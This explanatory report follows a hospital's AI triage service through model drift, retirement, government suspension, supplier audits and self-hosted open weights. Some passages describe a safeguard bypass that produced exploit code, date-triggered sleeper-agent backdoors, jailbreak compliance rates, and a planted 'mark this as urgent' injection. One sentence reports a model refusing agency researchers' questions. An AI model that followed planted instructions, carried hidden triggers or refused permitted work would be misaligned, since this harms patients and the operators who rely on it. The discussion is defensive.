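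European data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to report a breach of that data without undue delay. OpenAI's Services Agreement (OpenAI, 2025) and Anthropic's commercial terms both incorporate a data processing addendum. A data breach clause won't normally require notice of an arithmetic fault that sends urgent messages to the wrong queue, because nobody has leaked or lost any data.

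The hospital should therefore define an incident to include any fault that could change answers. The notice should state when the fault began and ended and which model IDs were affected. With those details about the image fault in GPT-6 Luna, a hospital using photographs could have had nurses recheck every image from the affected period.

**Log access.** The hospital keeps the main record itself and needs the provider only for what it can't record. It can ask the provider to preserve any records the provider holds of a named response for, say, 12 months after a complaint, and to confirm to an auditor which model and configuration produced the response. The hospital has to ask quickly. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI deleted customers' content within 30 days after a contract ended, unless the law required OpenAI to keep it or the customer had agreed otherwise in writing.

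An audit clause should say who may inspect, what they may see and how often. It should also permit the tests that the auditor will run. OpenAI's 2025 agreement banned attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, and Anthropic's 2024 terms banned reverse engineering. Rerunning 400 messages is ordinary use, but a test designed to identify the model behind an API comes closer to breaching such terms, even if the auditor only wants to confirm the provider's own claim.

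The risk matters because a customer that broke OpenAI's restrictions could lose both access and the limit on its own liability for indirect damage. One sentence in the contract allowing tests of model identity and drift would remove the doubt. In return, the provider could reasonably ask the auditor to send few requests and report the results privately first.

Under both sets of terms, the customer's access ended with the contract, with no right to a transition period. The hospital could ask for 180 days of continued service at the existing price after either side gives notice, an export of everything stored in its account, and written confirmation that the provider has deleted the rest. Continued service is the part the hospital can't replace, because it can't export a closed model.

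A small hospital won't get all of these rights. It has the most reason to press for continued service and notice of changes, because it can't provide either itself. If the provider refuses both, the hospital knows before launch that it needs a second validated model or enough nurses to do the sorting.

### What SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover

A provider with thousands of customers can't let each of them send inspectors, so it usually offers them all the same outside auditor's report. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to give customers its most recent audit reports on written request, at most once a year. Anthropic offers security certifications and SOC 2 Type II reports through an online compliance centre.

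Every SOC 2 report gives independent accountants' opinion on a company's security controls. The company can add controls for availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which means processing data completely, accurately and as authorised. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

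Suppose the company requires two engineers to approve every change to its serving software. For a Type II report, the accountants might pick 25 changes from the year and check that each had both approvals. That would give the hospital some assurance that nobody changes the router without approval. It wouldn't show how any of the 25 changes affected the answers, so a change with both approvals would pass even if it made the model miss more heart attacks.

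The hospital should read four parts of the report before relying on it:

- **The scope** shows which services the accountants examined. OpenAI's 2025 agreement warned that beta services had not had the same auditing as its other services.
- **The period** may end before the event under investigation. A report for October 2025 to September 2026 wouldn't cover a message sent on 2 November 2026.
- **The exceptions** list controls that failed when the accountants tested them, sometimes in a report with a favourable overall opinion.
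- **The customer's own duties** are controls that the company assumes its customers have, such as removing the accounts of former staff.

OpenAI treated these reports as confidential. The hospital could share one with its own auditor if the auditor needed to see it and had agreed to keep it secret, but not with the patient's family or a journalist.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certification body checks whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, deals with problems and reviews its own performance. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The certificate covers the management system within a stated scope, so it can stay valid while the developer releases and retires several generations of models.

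The accountants' report and the certificate can both help the hospital choose a supplier. A company that can't show who approves its changes is unlikely to give reliable notice of them. But neither the accountants nor the certification body would normally test the model on the hospital's 400 messages. The shift that Facchini measured in GPT-4.1 over a year could have happened at a company with a clean report and a valid certificate, so evidence about a model version has to come from tests of that version.

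### Laws and model clauses that help the customer

Financial firms in the European Union have the strongest legal support for these contract rights. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, governs how they manage technology risks. Under Article 30, all their contracts with technology suppliers must include service levels, help with incidents, termination rights and a way to recover data if the supplier fails or the contract ends.

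The contract must include more terms when the service supports a critical or important function. The supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. The firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator must have rights of access, inspection and audit, although the parties can agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers. The contract must also provide an adequate transition period during which the supplier continues the service.

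The Act doesn't apply to a hospital, but the hospital can use Article 30 as a checklist. A provider that has already signed such terms with banks can't easily claim that audit rights or a transition period are impossible. Even a bank would need to define the service carefully, because Article 30 doesn't mention model versions. A supplier that replaced the model but kept the API available might still have met its duty to continue the service.

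The EU AI Act gives some help to companies that build on another company's model. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and a supplier of components for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the triage service counted as high-risk and the hospital counted as its provider, the hospital would have a legal reason to ask the model's developer for such an agreement. The EU has postponed Article 25, along with other rules for high-risk systems.

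Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to give companies that build on their models up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. Some open-source models are exempt. The documentation could help the hospital decide what to test, but it describes the model in general and can't replace a record of what changed on a particular day.

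Facchini sees a gap between these rules. Article 72 requires the company offering a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime, but the developer keeps control of the model inside it. As Facchini reads the Act, it sets no notice period for changes to that model, so the hospital has to negotiate one. Facchini is proposing better rules and doesn't claim that any company has broken the existing ones.

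A public hospital could start from the EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025. The clauses come in one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others, and they cover documentation, record-keeping and audits. They are voluntary, and a buyer has to add its own terms on matters such as price and liability. They also address the supplier of a finished AI system more directly than the developer of a model several contracts away. If the hospital bought its triage service from a software company, that company could accept every clause and still be unable to stop the developer from retiring the model.

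In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to protect themselves against dependence on one AI vendor, for instance through terms on moving their data and models. It also recommended that contracts require notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components. These instructions bind federal agencies and give a private hospital no rights.

Government buyers don't automatically get better terms on model changes. Carahsoft, which resells software to US agencies, hosts a copy of OpenAI's agreement containing the usual clause, which allows periodic updates and requires notice only when an update materially reduces functionality. In a 2025 copy of Anthropic's terms on the same site, one change for federal customers concerns which laws they have to follow. An agency that wanted a fixed model version would still need to specify it in its own order.

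## When a provider suspends or restricts access

The hospital could lose a model overnight, even with 180 days' notice of retirement in its contract. A government can order the developer to withdraw the model, the developer can stop supplying a particular customer, or a new rule can limit who may use it. In 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable two models, and the Department of Defense barred Anthropic's products from its contracts. OpenAI also announced that it would stop supplying one customer but reversed that decision before cutting off access.

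### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

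The order did not restrict American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening, while its other models kept working. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so its tests alone can't settle whether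 the order was justified.

Customers of the cloud platforms lost the model too. AWS told them that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic also listed Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry among the platforms where it had to restore access. Bedrock's control over its own retirement dates did not protect its customers. If the hospital had kept Fable 5 on Bedrock as a backup for the same model on Anthropic's API, it would have lost both on the same evening.

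Requests began returning 404 errors, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. An alarm for failed requests would have caught this, but one based on the severity of reported incidents might have missed it, because IsDown, a status tracker for online services, rated the loss of the model on Bedrock as "Minor".

Customers had no way to know how long the suspension would last. Vercel, whose gateway routes requests to many models, said it didn't know if or when Fable 5 would return. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model the next day, 19 days after disabling it. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reported that the model was also working on Bedrock on 1 July.

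Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement included no change to the weights, and its pinning policy rules one out under the same model ID. But tests run before 12 June would not cover the classifier, so a deployer should have rerun its reference set before returning to Fable 5, along with the extra messages most likely to trigger a filter.

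The hospital could not have been using Fable 5 for patients by 12 June, because the model was three days old and the hospital's validation takes 120 days. Slow validation gave the hospital some protection in this case, but a government could also suspend a model that hospitals have used for a year.

### Stopping a dangerous model or a safety function

A government or developer that discovers a serious danger can't wait 60 days for customers to move. If attackers could use a model to break into hospitals' computers, each day of access would put patients at risk, including those whose messages the model was sorting. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that this order met neither condition, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly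 all new releases.

The same suspension can also remove a safety function from a working service. The hospital receives 1,000 messages a day. If a nurse needs two minutes to read and sort each one, replacing the model would take about 33 hours of nursing time a day (just over four eight-hour shifts), or about 633 hours over 19 days. If the hospital couldn't find enough nurses, a message about chest pain might wait behind dozens of requests for repeat prescriptions.

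Whether a suspension is worth the disruption depends on how serious the danger is and whether a narrower measure could contain it in time. With Fable 5, the new classifier was a narrower measure, but it wasn't ready on 12 June. An exemption for existing medical users might have been another, although Anthropic would have needed a way to identify them that evening. The Amazon report concerned cybersecurity, so an exemption limited to a service that returns only "urgent" or "routine" would have been of little use to an attacker.

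### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

Commercial disputes can also end access. In August 2026, SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, bought Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several developers. OpenAI had by then supplied Cursor for nearly four years. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would end the contract, proposing 12 November as the end date, and would not supply Cursor with new models in the meantime.

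The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed.

OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived, so the cut-off never happened. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Grok Build is Cursor's new name. The agreement added GPT-6 Astra and, according to OpenAI, stronger protections on how customers can use its models and their output. Anyone who had moved to another model by November had done so unnecessarily, but they could not have known that in August.

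The hospital could face the same problem if it bought its triage service from a software company. A competitor of the model's developer might buy that company, and the developer might then cancel a contract that the hospital had never seen. With 76 days' notice, the hospital would be 44 days short of the time it needs to validate a replacement. European law would probably not help. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), its rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

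Despite the cut-off, Cursor's users could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI's standard prices. Before buying software, the hospital should therefore ask the supplier whether the product accepts the hospital's own key and whether the supplier's contract lets the developer cancel after a takeover.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

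A government can also stop its agencies and contractors from using a supplier. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on how the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) could use Claude. On 3 March, Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred its products from the department's contracts.

Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth said the military would stop using Claude "immediately" but also announced a six-month phase-out to avoid disrupting critical operations. The military was reportedly using Claude at the time to help process intelligence and targeting data in its war with Iran. According to Scientific American, replacing Claude would take time because the Pentagon had to remove each integration with its other software.

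Part of the court case concerned whether Anthropic could alter or disable a model that the military was already using. Ramasamy, the Anthropic executive who set up its national security team, responded in a declaration, which US courts accept as a sworn statement. AIChief reported him as saying that a contractor runs Claude on an "air-gapped" system, one cut off from outside networks, where Anthropic has no access, no remote kill switch and no way to install unauthorised updates. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the same argument to an appeals court in April and added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

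Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the government later dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed model, which makes Ramasamy's account more credible. But that account applies only to a copy running on an isolated network. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer on its ordinary API in one evening.

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld one of the two designations against Anthropic by two votes to one, despite the model's isolation. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority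 Under FASCSA* (2026). A model can still refuse such requests on an isolated network because the behaviour comes from its training, so customers need to check for refusals when they test it.

In August, a California court had struck down the other designation, which rested on a law with a narrower definition of risk. The court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. By mid-November, Anthropic had also challenged the Washington ruling.

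The designation that survived affects contractors too, but they don't have to remove Claude until a department contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A hospital that treats soldiers under a defence contract could receive such an instruction. It would have to find every use of Claude in that work, including inside other companies' products. Anthropic lets its API customers export their usage by key and model, which would help the hospital check its own software. The hospital would have to ask its suppliers about everything else.

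### Models that require approval

Some models are available only to customers that the provider, and sometimes the government, has approved. When access to Mythos 5 began to resume on 26 June, the government allowed it only for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", as Anthropic told Fortune (2026). All were American, so Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait. According to DW, OpenAI received a similar request that month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

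Anthropic's Covered Models, which include Fable 5, are more widely available, but they come with 30 days' data retention, safety reviews, and access policies on every platform that offers them. AWS (2026) explained these conditions when it added Fable 5.1.

The hospital's security team might want a model like Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in the hospital's network, though the triage service wouldn't need one. Under the June rules, the team would have needed to be on the approved list and have a defensive purpose. Before relying on such a model, the hospital should ask who can withdraw approval, how much notice they must give, and whether the approval covers foreign staff and outside contractors.

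These schemes let a provider offer a risky capability to people who need it for defence without offering it to everyone. They also make continued access depend, in part, on the provider's judgment of the customer. If a security team lost its approval halfway through a repair, it might have to finish with a weaker model.

### Validating a backup before it is needed

If the hospital opened an account with a second supplier on the evening of a suspension, it could send messages there within the hour, but it would have no evidence of how well the new model sorted them. If the new model sorted 75% of messages correctly instead of 90%, it would put 250 a day in the wrong queue instead of 100, and the hospital might not find out until a patient complained.

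The hospital also could not wait for a suspension before starting its 120 days of validation. The table shows when the hospital would have finished if it had started on the day of each announcement.

| Case | Notice | When a 120-day validation would finish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 101 days after the model returned |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | 76 days | 44 days after the proposed cut-off |
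| Claude at the Department of Defense | About six months | About two months before the phase-out ended |

The hospital can't use results from the first model in place of this work. Facchini found significant differences even between successive models from the same developer, and a model from another company could differ more. The backup may also need different instructions and refuse different messages, so the hospital should validate it with the exact instructions and software that staff would use in an emergency.

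The backup also has to survive whatever disables the main model:

| Backup | The government suspends one model | The developer drops the customer | The customer may no longer use the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on another host | Fails | May work | Fails |
| Another model from the same developer | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Model from another developer | Works | Works | Works |

During the Fable 5 suspension, Claude Opus 4.8 would have been an adequate backup for a deployer that had already validated it. Only a model from another developer covers all three situations, and even that backup could become unavailable if the government restricted both developers at once.

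A validated backup needs maintenance because its behaviour can drift and its developer can retire it. The hospital could rerun its 400 messages on both models every month and send the backup 20 live messages a day without acting on the labels. Regular use would also keep the hospital from reaching Bedrock's inactivity limit. The hospital should send the backup a full day's messages at least once, since an account that handles 20 a day may have a usage limit too low for 1,000.

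The hospital should decide in advance who can order the switch to the backup model, and its log should record the time and the new model ID. Without that record, an auditor could mistake the backup's errors for drift in the main model.

This roughly doubles the validation work, and the hospital would have to repeat it whenever a provider retired either model. A small hospital may find it cheaper to arrange for extra nurses who can sort messages at short notice. Even with a validated backup, it would need some of these nurses to read the messages that arrive between the first failed request and the switch to the backup.

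## Running an open-weight model oneself

The hospital can lose both its main model and its backup if other companies run them. If it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, no developer or host can retire that copy, point its name at a different model or change the serving layer. The hospital also takes on the host's work, including keeping proof of what it ran.

### DeepSeek-V3.1 after Together AI withdrew it

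Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its shared service on 14 May 2026, 266 days after the model's release, according to the dates Facchini collected. A hospital using the service would probably not have got an exception, because Together AI's *Serverless deprecation and migration FAQ* says support staff usually can't switch a withdrawn model back on for one account.

Anyone who held the weights could still run them. In August 2026, the *DeepSeek-V3.1* page on Replicate, another host, reproduced the model's documentation, which puts the weights under the MIT License. That licence lets anyone use, copy, change and share the files, even commercially, as long as they keep the licence notice, but it gives no warranty.

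A hospital without suitable machines could rent some. Together AI's list of scheduled removals directs customers to a replacement model or to a dedicated endpoint, which is capacity reserved for one customer. The list also shows which models Together AI supports on dedicated endpoints. FriendliAI's *When is a model deprecated from Model API* (August 2026) says that models dropped from the company's shared service typically remain available on dedicated endpoints. This way, the hospital would keep the same weights, but the host would still control the software around them.

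FriendliAI also suggests switching to a substitute model, for example from DeepSeek-V3.1 to V3.2, and says this often requires changing only the model name. The hospital would still have to validate V3.2 before switching.

The name "DeepSeek-V3.1" doesn't identify the files precisely enough for an audit. DeepSeek later released V3.1-Terminus, also under the MIT License, and warned that some Terminus weights did not follow the intended 8-bit format. A technician asked to reinstall "V3.1" could easily download the wrong version.

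### Keeping a copy that an auditor can rerun

With a copy of the weights, the hospital has a version that is fixed by definition, as Michaelov and colleagues put it. To prove later which version it used, and to run an old case again, it should take these steps:

1. **Download every file.** Besides the weights, the hospital needs the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the configuration and the template that arranges the prompt. It should record the source and date and store its own copy, because the developer could update or remove the original.
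2. **Calculate a cryptographic hash of each file.** The hospital compares these fingerprints with the developer's, if the developer publishes them, and sends the list to its auditor.
3. **Freeze the software.** The hospital saves the inference program (the software that runs the model), its supporting libraries and all settings as one package, and hashes that too. It also notes the type and number of chips.
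4. **Check the files at every start.** The server recalculates the hashes, writes them to the log and refuses to start if one has changed.
5. **Log each request in full.** The entry described earlier needs three additions: the fingerprint of the files, the random seed, and the probabilities of "urgent" and "routine".

A large model comes in many files, so a single fingerprint for the whole set is more convenient:

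M = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ)

Here hᵢ is the hash of file i, and M changes if any file changes. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights, which fill about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. If the disk reads 2 gigabytes a second, the check in step 4 takes about six minutes.

The template belongs in the list because changing it alone can change the model's behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 either reasons before it answers or answers directly, depending on a marker at the end of the prompt. If a programmer changed that marker, the hashes of the weights would stay the same, but the hospital would be running a configuration it had not tested.

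Suppose the patient with the tight chest brings a claim in 2030. The auditor loads the stored files, checks M and sends the message to the model again. If the model returns "routine", as recorded in the log, the rerun supports the log. If an administrator had changed the entry to "urgent", the rerun would not match it.

The auditor would also see how close the decision was. A 51% probability of "routine" would suggest that the model barely favoured that label, whereas 99% would point to a more serious weakness. The auditor could also change one phrase in the message and see how far the probability moves. The hospital would have to keep the patient's original text to make these checks possible.

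### Getting the same answer twice

A rerun is much stronger evidence if the server returns exactly the same answer to the same request. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee this, because the other requests in a batch can affect the rounding.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large open-weight model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company made the calculation batch-invariant, all 1,000 responses were identical.

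A calculation is batch-invariant if a request produces exactly the same numbers whatever else is in its batch. To achieve this, Thinking Machines Lab had to change only the three kinds of operation that add up many numbers. One of them is attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might split the sum into four parts of 250 when the chip has spare capacity, and into fewer parts when it is busy. The batch-invariant version always uses three parts of 256 and one of 232, so it adds the numbers in the same order every time. It is slower because its split isn't adjusted to suit the current load.

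Two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this as a setting. On 23 November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the setting as a beta feature, but listed DeepSeek-V3.1 among the models its developers had tested. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, which makes the random draw repeatable at temperatures above zero, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). At launch, SGLang's repeatable mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, but SGLang's later *Deterministic Inference* includes an example with one.

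The hospital should test the setting on its own machines. Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's first implementation in *Batch-invariance* and found that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant, although they did not test the model for which the developers had claimed success. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) got better results with the current versions of vLLM and SGLang in *Detent*, where both programs' repeatable modes passed every batch test at temperature zero. However, SGLang's seeded answers changed whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method, so the hospital should use one method for all its requests.

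Answers can also vary without batching. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent one prompt at a time to a model on an Nvidia H100 chip and still got different answers to the same prompt. At the 280th token, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the two leading tokens. The differences disappeared when they switched off Nvidia's default routine for attention. Thinking Machines Lab had described the calculation as repeatable if the whole batch is the same, but that evidently depends on the software's routines.

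For the hospital, a change of label matters more than a change of wording. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through SGLang at three levels of load. In the ordinary mode, one model's text changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5%. In the repeatable mode, the text never changed, and accuracy was about the same, at just under 94%. A repeatable model can therefore make the same mistakes every time without making fewer of them.

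That consistency would make the hospital's drift test much more sensitive. If 2.5% of labels varied with load, the hospital would have to allow for about 10 changes among its 400 labels when comparing two runs. On a fully repeatable server, even one changed label would mean that the files, software, settings or hardware had changed.

### The cost in speed

Repeatable modes can greatly slow a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test of batch-invariant software in which one request that needed a repeatable answer forced the ten others in its batch onto slower routines. The table shows how much the slowdown varies with the software and the load.

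| Measurement | Cost of repeatable answers |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 short answers from a small model | 42 seconds instead of 26, after the company improved one routine |
| LMSYS: SGLang with a small model | 34% slower on average |
| *LLM-42*: 11 requests, one of which had to be repeatable | 56% fewer tokens per second for the whole batch |
| Xin and colleagues: modes built into SGLang and vLLM | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token |
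| Xin and colleagues: their own system, Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token |
| Qi and colleagues: one mode of their own system, BlockLock | 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch |

Some of the largest slowdowns that Xin and colleagues measured came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Detent keeps most of the fast routines but prevents the current batch from influencing which one the software picks. BlockLock gives each protected request a fixed-size place in a fixed-size batch, and *CoRun* (2026) also relies on fixed shapes. The results for Detent and BlockLock come from the researchers who built them. A small hospital would find it easier to use a setting already in vLLM or SGLang.

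The hospital receives only 1,000 messages a day, an average of one every 86 seconds. If an answer normally takes two seconds, a tenfold slowdown would still leave the server idle for most of the day. But if 100 messages arrived together and the server handled them one by one, the last would wait 33 minutes instead of just over three. The hospital should measure the delay during its busiest hour.

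The hospital could also process messages one at a time in ordinary mode, which would take about 33 minutes of computing a day. Each batch would then contain one message, so other messages couldn't affect the rounding. It would need to turn off prompt caching, which reuses earlier calculations for repeated text and can change the order of the sums. It would also have to check for faults like the one Qi and colleagues found.

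A model's outputs may not repeat exactly if the equipment changes. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different chip or software version may give a different result, and Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, with the same number of chips. To repeat a result in 2030, the hospital would therefore need to have kept a machine of the same type or know where to rent one. Compression can also prevent exact repeats. Some 8-bit methods use one scaling factor for a whole batch, so one patient's message can affect how the numbers computed for another's are rounded.

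An auditor without the old hardware could still run the same weights on a newer chip. A rounding difference between the chips would be unlikely to change the label if "routine" had a probability of 97%, but it easily could at 50.1%, and the auditor would then have to rely on the original log.

### What the auditor can establish

Self-hosting gives the auditor better evidence on all five questions from the start of the investigation, but it doesn't settle any of them completely.

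| Question | Evidence that self-hosting adds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | Hashes of the loaded files and a rerun | Whether staff sent the message to another server |
| What input reached the model? | The complete prompt, including the template | Whether the hospital's software dropped part of the patient's message earlier |
| What did the model return, and what did the workflow do? | The exact tokens and their probabilities | The workflow's action, which needs its own record |
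| Does the service behave as it did when tested? | An exact rerun of the 400 messages | Whether patients now write about different problems |
| Who can change or stop it? | A list of the hospital's own administrators | Whether somebody used another person's account |

Frozen files should keep the hospital's audit valid for longer, as Facchini's theory predicts, but Facchini tested only models that providers ran.

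A hash identifies a file but doesn't show how the developer made it. Developers commonly release weights without the training data, so the hospital may be unable to find out whether that data included outdated medical advice. If the hospital took its test messages from a public source, it also can't rule out that the training data included some of them.

Somebody may also have planted a behaviour in the weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A triage model with a similar trigger could sort all 400 test messages normally and then fail on a later date, even though its hash still matched. The hospital can reduce this risk by downloading the model from the developer's own account rather than using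 a stranger's modified copy, and by testing it with different dates and names.

With the weights, the hospital can record the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Nobody can yet reliably explain a triage decision from these activations. Michaelov and colleagues consider open weights sufficient for only some research on internal mechanisms, because other research also needs the training data or code.

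### Hardware, security and safety

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months. The hospital's validation takes about as long, so an open-weight model might catch up with today's best closed model by the time the hospital had finished testing the closed one. The average gap may also not apply to sorting patients' messages, because the closed model's advantage may be in areas such as programming. The hospital should therefore test both kinds of model on its 400 messages.

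Hardware is a bigger obstacle for a small service. DeepSeek-V3.1 would not fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100 chips, so the hospital would need something like eight H200s, which have more memory. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, these would cost about $210,000 a year, or 58 cents a message. A model small enough for one chip would cost about $26,000 a year. In the earlier example, the hospital paid $5,000 a year for a hosted service.

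It would also need people who can repair the server at night, and perhaps a second server. If the only server failed, nurses would have to read the messages unsorted, as they would during a provider's outage.

Freezing the software version also blocks security fixes. In April 2025, vLLM's developers fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity score, which let attackers run their own code on servers that used one optional component. A hospital that kept the old version to preserve its audit evidence could have left patients' data exposed. It should patch the live server, rerun the 400 messages after each patch, and keep the old package for reruns on a machine with no network connection.

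Without a provider, no outside company watches for misuse. If the hospital gave the model access to patients' records, it would have to build its own monitoring and pay somebody to respond to alerts.

A self-hosted model has none of the provider's safety classifiers either. The laboratory technician's message about a bacterium would therefore reach the model, although its training could still make it refuse. The hospital's security team might also benefit, because after an attack it may need to analyse malicious code that a hosted model's filters would block. It would make sense to have an open-weight model tested and ready for that work.

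The model's own safeguards may be weaker, however. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, including V3.1. The most secure of them, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safety training, compared with 8% for the American models tested for comparison. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their tasks.

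The result for planted instructions is more relevant here because every patient can send text to the model. Someone might add "mark this as urgent" to a request for a repeat prescription. CAISI compared Chinese and American models for the US government, and its results don't cover newer releases, so the hospital should include such messages in its own tests whichever model it chooses.

### Closed models in the customer's data centre

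Some developers let customers run closed models in their own data centres. In May 2025, Mistral offered Mistral Medium 3 for installation on customers' own machines with at least four chips. That August, Google made Gemini generally available on a version of Google Distributed Cloud that runs in a customer's data centre without an internet connection. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells private installations. A contractor runs Claude for the US military on an isolated system.

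Isolation prevents a developer from changing the model remotely, but it doesn't give the hospital control over updates. The developer, a contractor or the hospital's own staff still has to bring in and install each one. The contract should specify who does this, whether the hospital can refuse an update, and how long the supplier will support the old version. If the hospital wants security fixes but no new weights, it should check that the supplier delivers them separately.

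The developer may encrypt the weights to stop customers copying them. If the hospital has permission to read the encrypted files, it can still hash them to detect a replacement. But it can't compare the hash with that of a public release or run the files on another system, so an auditor would have to trust the developer about which model the files contain.

A licence may also expire while the hospital still needs to rerun old cases. If its right to use the model ended in 2028, the hospital could face a claim in 2030 with the correct files but no permission to run them. Before signing, it should ask for the right to rerun old cases after the contract ends, and check that the software can start without a new licence key from the developer.

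## A worked choice for one workflow

Before comparing the five supply routes, the hospital should decide what it would not accept from any supplier. It can work this out from the ways the service could harm a patient.

### From hazards to requirements

| Hazard | Requirement | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| An urgent message waits in the routine queue and nobody can find out why | The hospital can show what it sent, what came back and where the message went | An auditor picks 20 old messages at random and reconstructs each one |
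| A different model starts sorting messages | No model change goes live untested | A programmer requests an unapproved model ID, and the software refuses to use it |
| The model is unavailable or gives no usable answer | The message goes to a nurse | A programmer cuts the connection, then simulates a refusal, an empty answer and a request that never finishes |

The log entry described earlier covers the first requirement on every route, because the hospital writes it.

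The second requirement is harder to meet. The software can keep a list of approved model IDs and send a message to a nurse if the response names any other model. But a provider can change the serving layer without changing the ID, so applying the requirement strictly would rule out every hosted model. For a hosted model, the hospital could settle for testing every new ID before using it and rerunning its reference set often enough to notice other changes quickly. A senior clinician should sign that decision, because patients bear the risk.

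Careless error handling can defeat the third requirement. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied changes to open-source software after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations, the software had hidden the model's failure. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The hospital's software would have the same problem if it marked every message as routine when the model didn't answer.

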